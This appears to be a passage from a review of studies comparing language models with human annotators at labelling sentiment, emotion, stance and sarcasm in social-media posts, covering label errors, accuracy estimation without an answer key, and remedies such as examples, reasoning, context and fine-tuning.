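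Scoring against the writers' own labels can reverse the ranking of models and people. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social-media posts from 123 people, who labelled their own posts with emotions from a list of 27 or as "neutral". Outside readers and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tried to predict those labels.

| | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
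|---|---|---|---|
| Readers unlike the writer | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Readers of the same age group, gender and race | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Measured against the writers, the models did better than the readers because they found more of the emotions with about the same precision. Using the readers' vote as the standard would have made the readers right by definition. Part of the models' lead may come from the voting. With so many labels to choose from, readers who each notice something different may not reach a majority for any emotion, whereas the models agreed with one another more often. Both groups' low scores show how little of a writer's feeling a stranger can recover from a post, although more than half of these posts included images as well as text.

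Writers' rephrasings of their own posts could also help test whether a model relies too much on wording. *IISERB Brains at SemEval 2022 Task 6* (2022), a competition entry, reports that the organisers collected rephrasings for 867 sarcastic tweets. Each rephrasing keeps the tweet's intended meaning but changes the wording. If a model labelled the original positive and the rephrasing negative, either the wording misled it or it lacked context that the writer had.

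### Doubtful labels in crisis tweets

Labels can also be wrong because the categories are confused. McDaniel, Scheele and Liu (2024) describe such a case in *Zero-Shot Classification of Crisis Tweets Using Instruction-Finetuned Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on CrisisBench, which merges several collections of disaster tweets. The models did reasonably well at deciding whether a tweet was informative. GPT-4o's F1 score, weighted by class size, was 0.828, compared with 0.883 for a fine-tuned classifier. Scores were much lower on a task with 16 categories.

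Merging the original collections into CrisisBench had made some categories inconsistent. One collection counted personal updates under "affected individual", but CrisisBench has a separate category for them. A model could label such a tweet correctly only by guessing which collection it came from.

McDaniel and colleagues therefore relabelled 75 tweets from each of three categories. Every tweet in the sample had received the category from Claude, from the reference label or from both, and the researchers judged whether it fitted the description in the prompt without seeing who had chosen it. Their published percentages imply these counts:

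| Category | Claude and reference label differed | Researchers sided with Claude | Researchers sided with reference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected individual | 65 | 50 | 15 |
| Caution and advice | 64 | 27 | 37 |
| Disease | 33 | 20 | 13 |

McDaniel and colleagues attribute most of the models' decline on the 16-category task to ambiguous posts and labels. Their relabelling of two weak categories supports this for "affected individual", where most of Claude's apparent errors were faults in the reference labels. It supports it much less for "caution and advice", where the researchers agreed with the reference label more often than with Claude, so many of those errors were real. The researchers had also written the category descriptions they were judging by, which may have made them more likely to agree with a model that followed those descriptions.

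The sample includes 63 tweets that Claude and the reference label had both put in the category, and the researchers rejected 11 of them. Comparing Claude's answers with the reference labels would never reveal these errors. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) also reviewed 46 texts that GPT-4o or o3-mini had apparently misclassified, and found that many of the mistakes were the annotators'. Correcting the scores would have raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 91%. However, that review covered only texts where the model and the annotators disagreed, so it could raise a model's score but never lower it.

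These tests cover topics and arguments, so they don't show how many *tone* labels are wrong. They do show that a low score can have a cause unrelated to how a model interprets text. The earlier regressions on disaster tweets also used crowd workers' labels as the correct answers.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Denis-Robichaud, Carabin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach*, estimated the accuracy of people and models together, without assuming that any of them was right. They used 801 Canadian tweets about COVID-19 public health measures such as masks, vaccination and social distancing. Of these, 465 dated from the winter of 2020–21, before most adults could get a vaccine, and 336 from the following summer.

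Five crowd workers labelled each tweet as supporting the measures, opposing them or neutral. GPT-4o-mini, which Yang and colleagues used for science tweets, chose among the same three labels. The other classifier was a neural network built in 2018 for sentiment analysis.

| | In support | Neutral | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 337 | 269 | 195 |
| Older sentiment model | 244 | 499 | 58 |

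The study's "sentiment" labels actually record stance. The older model scored only how positive or negative a tweet sounded, and the researchers turned its scores into the three labels. An angry tweet about people who refuse masks would probably have received the wrong label, even if the model had scored its tone correctly.

The five annotators had a *Fleiss kappa* of 0.44. This measure extends Cohen's kappa to more than two people by looking at pairs. Five annotators form ten pairs, and if four of them call a tweet "against" and one calls it "neutral", six of the ten pairs agree. Averaging over all tweets gives the observed agreement, and the overall popularity of each label gives the agreement expected by chance. If the three labels had been equally popular, chance agreement would have been 33%, and a kappa of 0.44 would mean that two annotators agreed on

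0.33 + 0.44 × (1 − 0.33) ≈ 63%

of tweets. The annotators of a separate sample had little trouble naming the topic, with kappas of 0.81 to 0.91. Nor is the problem peculiar to crowd workers. Denis-Robichaud and colleagues cite a study of Croatian COVID-19 tweets in which kappa among six experts ranged from 0.33 to 0.62.

They estimated accuracy anyway using *latent class analysis*, a method borrowed from medicine, where doctors may have several imperfect tests for a disease and no perfect one. The method treats the true label of each tweet as unknown and estimates the error rates that best explain how often the labellers produce each combination of answers.

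A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose that half the tweets are against the measures, and that all labellers are right with the same probability *a* and make their mistakes independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If the labellers agree on 68% of tweets, *a* is 0.8, and we can calculate this without knowing the correct label of any tweet. The equation has a second solution, 0.2, which would mean that the labellers are usually wrong. Denis-Robichaud and colleagues guarded against such solutions by assuming that the labellers' typical accuracy was above one half.

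Their own analysis is less restrictive. It allows each labeller its own *sensitivity*, the share of tweets in a category that it assigns to that category, and its own *specificity*, the share of other tweets that it leaves out. It also allows the share of tweets in the category to differ between the two periods. Seven yes-or-no answers can combine in 128 ways, so two periods supply 254 independent frequencies for estimating 108 quantities. Eighty-four of those quantities allow for mistakes that labellers share because they all read the same words.

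No such analysis can detect every mistake that labellers share. If all seven labellers took a sarcastic tweet at face value, their unanimous answers would look like strong evidence that it was sincere. The "true" label here is therefore closer to the stance readers perceive than to the one the writer intended.

| Category | GPT-4o-mini: sensitivity | GPT-4o-mini: specificity | Older model: sensitivity | Older model: specificity |
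|---|---|---|---|---|
| In support | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Neutral | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Against | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.93 |

GPT-4o-mini correctly identified 63% of the tweets that opposed the measures, while most of the annotators identified between 54% and 61%. But it also mislabelled 16% of the other tweets as opposed, and no annotator did this with more than 6%. It labelled about a third of the neutral tweets as for or against, an error called polarity over-assignment, which four of the five annotators made less often. These estimates already allow for the annotators' own mistakes. The study did not examine emojis, hashtags or individual words, so it can't show whether they caused the model's errors.

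### Correcting a survey of opinion

Even modest error rates can badly distort an estimate of public opinion. The tweets that a model labels "against" include the real ones it finds and the others it wrongly adds:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

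GPT-4o-mini labelled 195 of the 801 tweets "against", or 24.3%. The corrected share is

(0.243 + 0.84 − 1) ÷ (0.63 + 0.84 − 1) ≈ 18%

On these figures, about 142 tweets were really against the measures. The model found 90 of them and missed 52. It also wrongly labeled 105 other tweets "against", so more than half of its "against" labels were wrong.

The corrected share of tweets against the measures depends heavily on the model's specificity, which has a 95% probability of being between 0.80 and 0.87 in the study. Over that range, the corrected share runs from about 10% to 23%. Sensitivity matters less, since its range of 0.57 to 0.70 moves the share only between about 15% and 20%. False alarms have more effect because most tweets are not against the measures, and the model can mislabel any of them. If nobody opposed the measures, the model would still label 16% of tweets as opposed.

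Trends need correcting too. If the model's accuracy stays the same, a rise of 5 points in the observed share corresponds to a rise of nearly 11 points in the true share (5 divided by 0.47). The accuracy may change if people start to write about the subject differently or become more sarcastic.

The 18% shows the size of the effect but is not a reliable estimate for these tweets. The older model labelled 58 of the same tweets "against", and the same correction gives a true share of about 1%. But the accuracy and precision that Denis-Robichaud and colleagues report for the two models imply a share of around 30%. At that share, the older model should have labelled at least 117 tweets "against", even with the most favourable values in the published ranges. Either the counts or the accuracy estimates must be wrong, so anyone who wants to use these error rates should first resolve the conflict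 from the published data.

The correction also assumes that each tweet has one true label. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić's *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) instead estimates how each group of readers would rate a set of texts. GPT-5.2 rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, and with each of three prompts its uncorrected ratings missed the averages of three age groups by at least 14 percentage points on average. Correcting them with a sample of human ratings reduced the error to between 4 and 6 points. GPT-5.2 did worst for readers aged 50 and over, so a single label from the model would have represented some readers better than others.

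### What disagreement cannot excuse

The strongest recent case for the rival view comes from Nakamura and colleagues. In their political science tasks, three doctoral students followed the same written instructions as the models, working separately and without discussing difficult texts. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. When the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions, people agreed more with one another and with the models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that researchers should not automatically prefer the human label when the two differ.

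That conclusion is reasonable for an average text, but similar overall agreement can hide a specific weakness. Suppose 5% of posts are sarcastic, and people understand all of them while a model understands none. The model's overall agreement with people would fall by only 5 points, which is hard to detect with the 100 texts that Nakamura and colleagues drew for each task. Excusing an error as ambiguity requires evidence that people disagreed about that particular post or posts like it.

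GPT-4 did poorly on one category of YouTube and X comments that human readers largely agreed about. *A Comparison of Human and ChatGPT Classification Performance* (Green, Shea and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 560 comments in which people object to what someone else has posted. The models had to recognise seven tactics, including personal attacks and "content threats", which attack what a person wrote instead of the person. Crowd workers agreed well about content threats, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When GPT-4 was given a definition and answered yes or no, it found 64 of the 87 content threats but also wrongly flagged about 308 of the other 473 comments, which gave it an F1 score of 0.28.

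The surface-cue explanation predicts some of the errors that Green and colleagues describe. GPT-4 took "LET'S GO BRANDON", a coded insult to Joe Biden, as support for someone named Brandon. It labelled a comment that told another user to "stfu and go away" as a content threat, apparently because the comment also contained words such as "murder" and "racist". It also missed the insult in a row of clown and sheep emojis, which suggests that it gave this cue too little weight, or at least had not learned what it meant.

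Unequal instructions might explain the poor score on content threats, but ambiguous comments can't. The crowd workers had each trained on one tactic and passed a quiz, while GPT-4 had only the prompt. With a different prompt, which listed all the definitions with examples, it found just 7 of the 87 content threats. The tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so they are weak evidence about current models. GPT-3.5's errors on insults with an added cheerful emoji are harder to excuse, because annotators had agreed that the insults were still hateful.

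Some newer models also disagree with people about posts that people find clear. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* had four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, label 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times each. It then compared the spread of their answers with the spread of the annotators' using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical spreads and 1 for spreads that don't overlap. The divergence was highest on comments that divided the annotators, as the rival view predicts. But even on comments where every annotator had chosen the same emotion, it averaged 0.31 to 0.56, depending on the model. For a single such comment, 0.31 would mean that the model gave the annotators' answer about half the time, and 0.56 about a quarter of the time.

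A fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier averaged 0.10 on the same comments, so the labels were at least predictable from the text. But RoBERTa may have had an advantage because its training examples showed how these annotators used the 28 labels, including how they distinguished "annoyance" from "disapproval". The four models had to infer this from the prompt.

The models matched people best on emotions that writers tend to name, such as gratitude and love, and worst on approval and realisation. Across the 28 categories, the correlation between how explicit the wording was and how well the models matched people was 0.51. This pattern could arise because the models relied on emotion words, or because the annotators themselves found emotions easier to identify when the wording was explicit. Testing the models on comments that contain no emotion words but on which all annotators agree would help to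 separate these explanations.

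## Trials of remedies and what they reveal about the cause

When a remedy works, it is evidence of what caused the error. If a model mislabels the tram complaint because it gives too much weight to "Love it", rewording the post should help more than defining "positive". If it mislabels the lecture notice because it has no definition of "neutral", supplying one should help more. Most remedies change several things at once, so the evidence rarely isolates a single cause.

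| Remedy | What it gives the model | Explanation favoured if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the labels | the annotators' meaning of "positive" or "neutral" | undefined category |
| Labelled examples | the same, plus a hint of how common each label is | undefined category, or wrong starting odds |
| Step-by-step reasoning | a chance to weigh the words already in the post | over-reliance on cues |
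| Thread or author | facts that the post leaves out | missing context |
| Rewriting without sarcasm | wording that matches the tone | over-reliance on cues |
| Fine-tuning | the annotators' habits and the dataset's quirks | several at once |

### Definitions and examples

Definitions moved many of GPT-4o-mini's labels for science tweets from positive to neutral, and labelled examples seem to have some of the same effect. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models*, two small models labelled 1,000 German tweets. Both used "neutral" too rarely at first, so the researchers chose a neutral tweet when they gave one example and included extra neutral tweets when they gave several.

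| Prompt | Neutral tweets recognised by GPT-4o-mini | Neutral tweets recognised by Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 52% | 37% |
| One neutral example | 60% | 51% |
| Several examples | 74% | 50% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 28% | 36% |

A single example tweet can show a model where neutral ends and positive begins, though it can't teach the model how Germans use hashtags. GPT-4o-mini's other results also suggest that the examples moved this boundary. With several examples, it recognised 60% of the positive tweets instead of 72%, but 71% of its positive labels were right instead of 58%. Its macro F1 also rose, so the examples did more than replace one kind of error with another. The surplus of neutral examples may also have led the model to expect neutral tweets to be common, which would correct its starting odds without changing how much weight it gives each cue.

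An example doesn't always bias a model towards that example's label. With a single ironic tweet as the example in the irony test, Gemini recognised 28% of the non-ironic tweets, up from 6% without it.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, gave open models up to 50 examples. On product reviews with five sentiment labels, Qwen3-32B's F1 rose from 75.7% to 89.0%. On Reddit comments with 27 emotion labels, it rose only from 34.7% to 39.8%. These are the best scores from seven prompt sizes, so they slightly overstate how much the examples help.

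Describing the topic can also help. Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, had GPT-4o-mini write a short description of each target, such as face masks, and added it to the prompts of four open models. When the prompts included no examples, macro F1 rose by an average of 5.1 points on the stance tweets from Mohammad and colleagues and 3.5 points on tweets about company mergers, but fell by 0.4 points on German tweets about COVID-19 measures. Since a description of face masks contains no advice about hashtags or cheerful words, the gains suggest that the models had lacked background information or a clear definition of the question.

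### Step-by-step reasoning

Asking a model to reason in writing before it answers adds no information. If its labels improve, the post already contained what it needed.

GPT-4o-mini's labels got worse with reasoning. Reasoning without an example nearly halved the share of neutral German tweets it recognised, so it labelled more of them as positive or negative. On English tweets, it recognised 89% of the ironic ones, up from 80%, but only 38% of the non-ironic ones, down from 67%. One non-ironic tweet called it "kind of amazing" that Denver had obtained two basketball players for one. GPT-4o-mini labelled this tweet correctly with the basic prompt, but reasoning led it to give the phrase too much weight as a possible sign of irony and change its answer.

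Gemini 1.5 Flash's weighted F1 for irony rose from 0.41 to 0.60 when the prompt asked for reasoning and included a worked example. Most of the gain probably came from the example, since an ordinary example without reasoning raised the score to 0.57, while reasoning without an example raised it only to 0.44.

*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested newer models on 1,400 tweets that their writers had labelled as sarcastic or not. The models either answered directly or first wrote a long chain of reasoning. As with Claude 3.5 on the irony tweets, we can work out from the published accuracy and F1 scores which errors changed. The last two columns are in percentage points of all tweets.

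| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, long reasoning | Change in missed sarcasm | Change in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.8% | 70.9% | −1 | −11 |
| Kimi-K2 | 61.4% | 77.2% | +1 | −17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.8% | 86.5% | 0 | −3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.9% | 73.9% | 0 | +1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 68.3% | 67.3% | 0 | +1 |

Where reasoning helped, it did so almost entirely by reducing these models' main error, which was labeling sincere tweets as sarcastic. If the models had mainly taken cheerful words at face value, reasoning should have reduced the number of sarcastic tweets they missed. A hashtag or gushing phrase may have caused some of the mislabeling, but Guo and colleagues did not sort the errors by cue.

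Their results also change the picture for the SemEval irony tweets, on which GPT-5 had scored 72.6%. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 85.4% with direct answers and 86.9% with long reasoning. It saw no more of the conversation than GPT-5 did, so missing context can't explain most of GPT-5's errors. (The prompts differed, and the tweets and their labels have been public since 2018, so GPT-5.2 may have met them in training.)

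For sentiment and emotion, the benefit of reasoning varies with the task. Huang and Wang compared models with reasoning turned on and off. Reasoning helped in 12 of 14 comparisons on Reddit comments, 6 of 14 on product reviews and 9 of 14 on film reviews with two labels. They attribute the difference to the number of labels, since telling "disappointment" from "sadness" takes more reasoning than telling praise from complaint. The three datasets also differ in length and subject, so the number of labels may not be the only reason. When reasoning hurt, the models had often focused on a small fault in a clearly favourable review, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally labelled it negative.

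*Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025) reports a similar problem with financial texts. Direct answers matched human sentiment labels better than step-by-step answers did, and the models' labels tended to be worse when the reasoning was longer. Harder texts may have prompted longer reasoning, so the length may not have caused the errors.

GPT-5.2 is the newest model in these reasoning trials, since Piccolo and colleagues tested the later GPT-6 Luna with its reasoning switched off.

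### The thread and the author

If models misread tone because short posts lack context, showing them the surrounding conversation should help. Rafiuddin and Sen (2026) tested this in *C3T* with threads about rumours. They gave four families of open models each post alone, with the message it answered, or with a summary of the earlier messages. The added context helped, but the models were less reliable at identifying which earlier message had prompted a reply's sentiment. All four families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, date from 2023 or 2024.

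Adding context did not fix a related error in how models label toxic comments. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) examines the word "you", which is common in replies and which language models tend to treat as a sign of hostility. The models labelled comments as more toxic deeper in a thread, a trend that human labels did not show to the same degree. The study measures how much the models' trend exceeds the human one. When the models also saw the previous comment, which should have made clear that "you" was only part of a reply, this excess rose from 1.29 to 1.59 for Claude Haiku and barely changed for Claude Sonnet, from 1.41 to 1.42.

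Controlled edits in the same study showed that "you" caused only part of the rise in Haiku's false alarms with depth. Holding the number of second-person words constant cut the rise from 1.60 to 0.11, which suggested that "you" caused nearly all of it. But rewriting the replies removed only 15% of Haiku's excess, and rewriting the previous comments as well removed 25%. For Sonnet, the figures were 41% and 48%. Much of the effect must therefore come from other features of replies that accompany "you".

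Information about the author has an even less predictable effect. Beck and colleagues added several kinds of this information to their stance prompts. The figures below are average changes in macro F1 points across the four models prompted without examples.

| Added to the prompt | German COVID-19 tweets | English COVID-19 tweets | Tweets from Mohammad and colleagues | Merger tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
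| Username | −2.8 | +2.8 | +0.2 | −2.9 |
| Biography | −1.4 | +2.7 | +1.5 | −4.0 |
| Ten similar tweets by the author | not tested | +4.5 | 0.0 | −3.2 |
| Explanation of the tweet by GPT-4o-mini | −4.1 | −1.0 | −2.2 | −3.6 |

In the United States, opinions on masks often followed party lines, so a biography containing #Voteblue is useful evidence about an English COVID-19 tweet, but much less useful for a tweet about whether two companies will merge. The models apparently used such details anyway, and Beck and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble separating relevant context from irrelevant context. Results also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show.

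Context can also mislead models. Beck and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nguyen and Kim in which adding excerpts from Wikipedia or the web lowered stance scores by up to 27.9 points, because models tended to adopt the excerpt's stance. Explanations written by GPT-4o-mini lowered the average on all four datasets, possibly because they passed any misreading on to the next model.

None of these trials added the date of a post. The date might help with phrases such as "LET'S GO BRANDON", which became an insult only in 2021, and with emojis whose meaning has changed.

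### Rewriting tweets without sarcasm

Bhargava, Radaideh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Language Nuances on Sentiment Analysis*, tested rewriting and several kinds of training together. Two people labelled 10,000 tweets about nuclear power for sarcasm and for sentiment towards nuclear power. The researchers kept the 5,929 tweets whose sentiment both people labelled the same way. About 43% of these were sarcastic, and most of those were negative.

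They then trained three open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on three different collections. The last column does not appear in the study. It follows from the other scores and the 43% share:

accuracy on sincere tweets = (accuracy on all tweets − 0.43 × accuracy on sarcastic tweets) ÷ 0.57

| Training tweets | Model | All tweets | All tweets, sarcasm rewritten | Sarcastic tweets | Sincere tweets |
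|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Falcon | 50.2% | 67.5% | 31.3% | 64% |
| Nuclear power | Llama-2 | 52.5% | 67.5% | 36.9% | 64% |
| Nuclear power | Mistral | 51.9% | 69.5% | 35.2% | 64% |
| General | Falcon | 43.9% | 50.7% | 61.5% | 31% |
| General | Llama-2 | 48.0% | 52.6% | 73.6% | 29% |
| General | Mistral | 41.3% | 47.3% | 60.2% | 27% |
| Altered copies of the labelled tweets | Falcon | 81.5% | 84.2% | 84.4% | 79% |
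| Altered copies of the labelled tweets | Llama-2 | 81.9% | 83.1% | 86.3% | 79% |
| Altered copies of the labelled tweets | Mistral | 76.7% | 79.3% | 83.8% | 71% |

GPT-3.5 was told to rewrite the tweets to remove the sarcasm but keep the meaning and sentiment. This raised the overall accuracy of the models trained on nuclear-power tweets by 15.0 to 17.6 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives the gain as "up to 21%", but no gain in the tables matches that figure. If the whole improvement came from sarcastic tweets, accuracy on those roughly doubled, to between 72% and 76%.

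The models gave better labels once the wording matched the tone, which seems to favour the surface-cue explanation, but turning "Love it" into "I am fed up with it" supplies the answer as well as removing a misleading cue. GPT-3.5 had to identify what the writer meant before it could rewrite a sarcastic tweet correctly. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-3.5 could interpret many of the tweets and that the smaller models could read a plain statement. Deleting the cheerful words without adding angry ones could separate the two effects. Asking GPT-3.5 for the label directly would show whether the rewriting improved on what GPT-3.5 could do alone.

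GPT-3.5 sometimes made the sentiment more explicit even without any mention of sarcasm. In a separate trial, Bhargava and colleagues had it paraphrase tweets to tidy up broken English, and accuracy rose by 3 to 6 points. One original was a headline about Trump, an arms race and an "uncertain path". The paraphrase added that the *New York Times* "warns" of this, and Bhargava and colleagues list that addition as an aid to sentiment analysis. Software supplied the reference labels, so the gain may partly be because the models and the software agreed more often on plainer wording.

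The training labels also help explain the poor scores on sarcasm. Seven sentiment programs had labelled the nuclear-power tweets, and Bhargava and colleagues trained the models on tweets where at least five programs agreed. Some of those programs look words up in a list, so the models learned partly from labels based on wording, as earlier classifiers had learned from smileys. The programs also scored general sentiment, whereas the two people judged sentiment towards nuclear power and were told to label headlines neutral. That mismatch may explain why the models mislabelled about 36% of the *sincere* tweets.

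### Replacing emojis with words

Bhargava and colleagues also trained the models on 77,439 tweets with emojis, once with the symbols and once with descriptions such as "clown face" in their place. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points for Falcon and 2.9 for Llama-2, and fell by 0.9 for Mistral. They conclude that emojis add nothing of value to sentiment analysis on this subject.

The trial can't support that conclusion, because both versions contained the emojis' information. It shows only that these models process a symbol about as well as its description. Measuring an emoji's value requires a version without it, and a test of over-reliance would need tweets in which the emoji conflicts with the tone.

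### Training on general or altered tweets

The models trained on general tweets scored 60% to 74% on sarcastic tweets, about twice as high as those trained on nuclear-power tweets. Bhargava and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of sarcastic tweets in the general collection. A sarcasm detector flagged about 35% of the general tweets as sarcastic, compared with 4% of the nuclear-power tweets. However, 35% seems very high for ordinary tweets, and the detector may have mistaken sincere tweets for sarcastic ones, as many language models do.

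The scores on sincere tweets suggest that these models may have picked up a habit of answering "negative" rather than learned to understand sarcasm. They scored 27% to 31%, below the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels, and learning to understand sarcasm should not have this effect. Since most sarcastic tweets in the test were negative, a habit of answering "negative" would produce high scores on them and low scores on sincere tweets that were neutral or positive. It would also explain why rewriting gained these models only 5 to 7 points, since they would already have labelled most of the sarcastic tweets negative. Their scores on the few sarcastic tweets that were not negative would show which explanation is right.

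The models did best after training on tweets from the human-labelled set itself. Bhargava and colleagues reserved a fifth of the set for testing, made five altered copies of each remaining tweet by changing about 10% of the words, and trained the models on this enlarged set. Accuracy on sarcastic tweets reached 84% to 86%. The team credits the altered copies with making the models more robust.

The study reports no control in which the models trained on the same tweets without the copies. This was also the only training set with labels from the two people whose judgments counted as correct, so the models could have learned from it that headlines are neutral and that most sarcasm about nuclear power is hostile. Accuracy on sincere tweets also rose, from 64% to between 71% and 79%, so the training corrected more than misread sarcasm. The copies may have helped, but the study provides no evidence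 that they can replace new human labels.

Bhargava and colleagues also suggest that the models came close to human performance, since the two people had agreed on 59% of the original tweets and the best model trained on nuclear-power tweets scored 52.5%. These percentages are not comparable, because the models were tested only on tweets that the two people agreed on, which were presumably the clearer ones.

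### Fine-tuned classifiers against prompted models

Fine-tuning gave large improvements in older comparisons. *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (Gole and Miranskyy, 2025) tested models on replies from a Reddit politics forum, showing them the earlier messages in each thread. The writers had marked half of the replies as sarcastic with "/s". GPT-4, without examples, was right 70% of the time. Llama-2-13b, a much older and smaller model than those now in use, reached 83.5% after fine-tuning. Five human readers averaged 83%.

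GPT-4's accuracy and F1 of 0.75 imply that it recognised about 90% of the sarcastic replies but also flagged half of the sincere ones as sarcastic. For the fine-tuned Llama-2, the figures were about 83% and 16%. Fine-tuning thus led to fewer false alarms but a few more misses, as reasoning did in Kimi-K2. GPT-4 was given the thread, so missing context is unlikely to explain its false alarms.

A simple classifier that counted pairs of words, with no understanding of what anyone meant, scored 77% on the same replies, beating GPT-4. Its score shows how much a system can gain just by learning which phrases go with sarcasm in one forum. The fine-tuned Llama-2 had access to the same patterns. Fine-tuning can therefore raise a score by strengthening a model's reliance on surface cues, if those cues work equally well in the test set.

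This risk is greater with artificial data. Elmitwalli, Mehegan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing sentiment and intent analysis in public health*, fine-tuned Flan-T5, a small open model, on tweets about tobacco and e-cigarettes that GPT-4 had written. On artificial tweets, its accuracy rose from 65% to 94% for sentiment, and from 36% to 93% for telling tweets that favoured e-cigarettes from neutral and hostile ones. But the prompts for hostile tweets contained hashtags such as #VapingKills, and those for favourable tweets contained ones such as #VapingForQuitting. If GPT-4 copied these into the tweets, Flan-T5 could have learned to predict the label from hashtags that real tweets often lack.

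By 2026, prompted models had almost closed the gap with fine-tuned classifiers on average, though in the comparison by Piccolo and colleagues either approach could still outperform the other by a wide margin on a single dataset. If fine-tuned classifiers were generally better at weighing cues, their advantage should not reverse so easily. The pattern fits better with differences in how annotators used the labels, which a model can learn through fine-tuning but a short prompt often leaves out.
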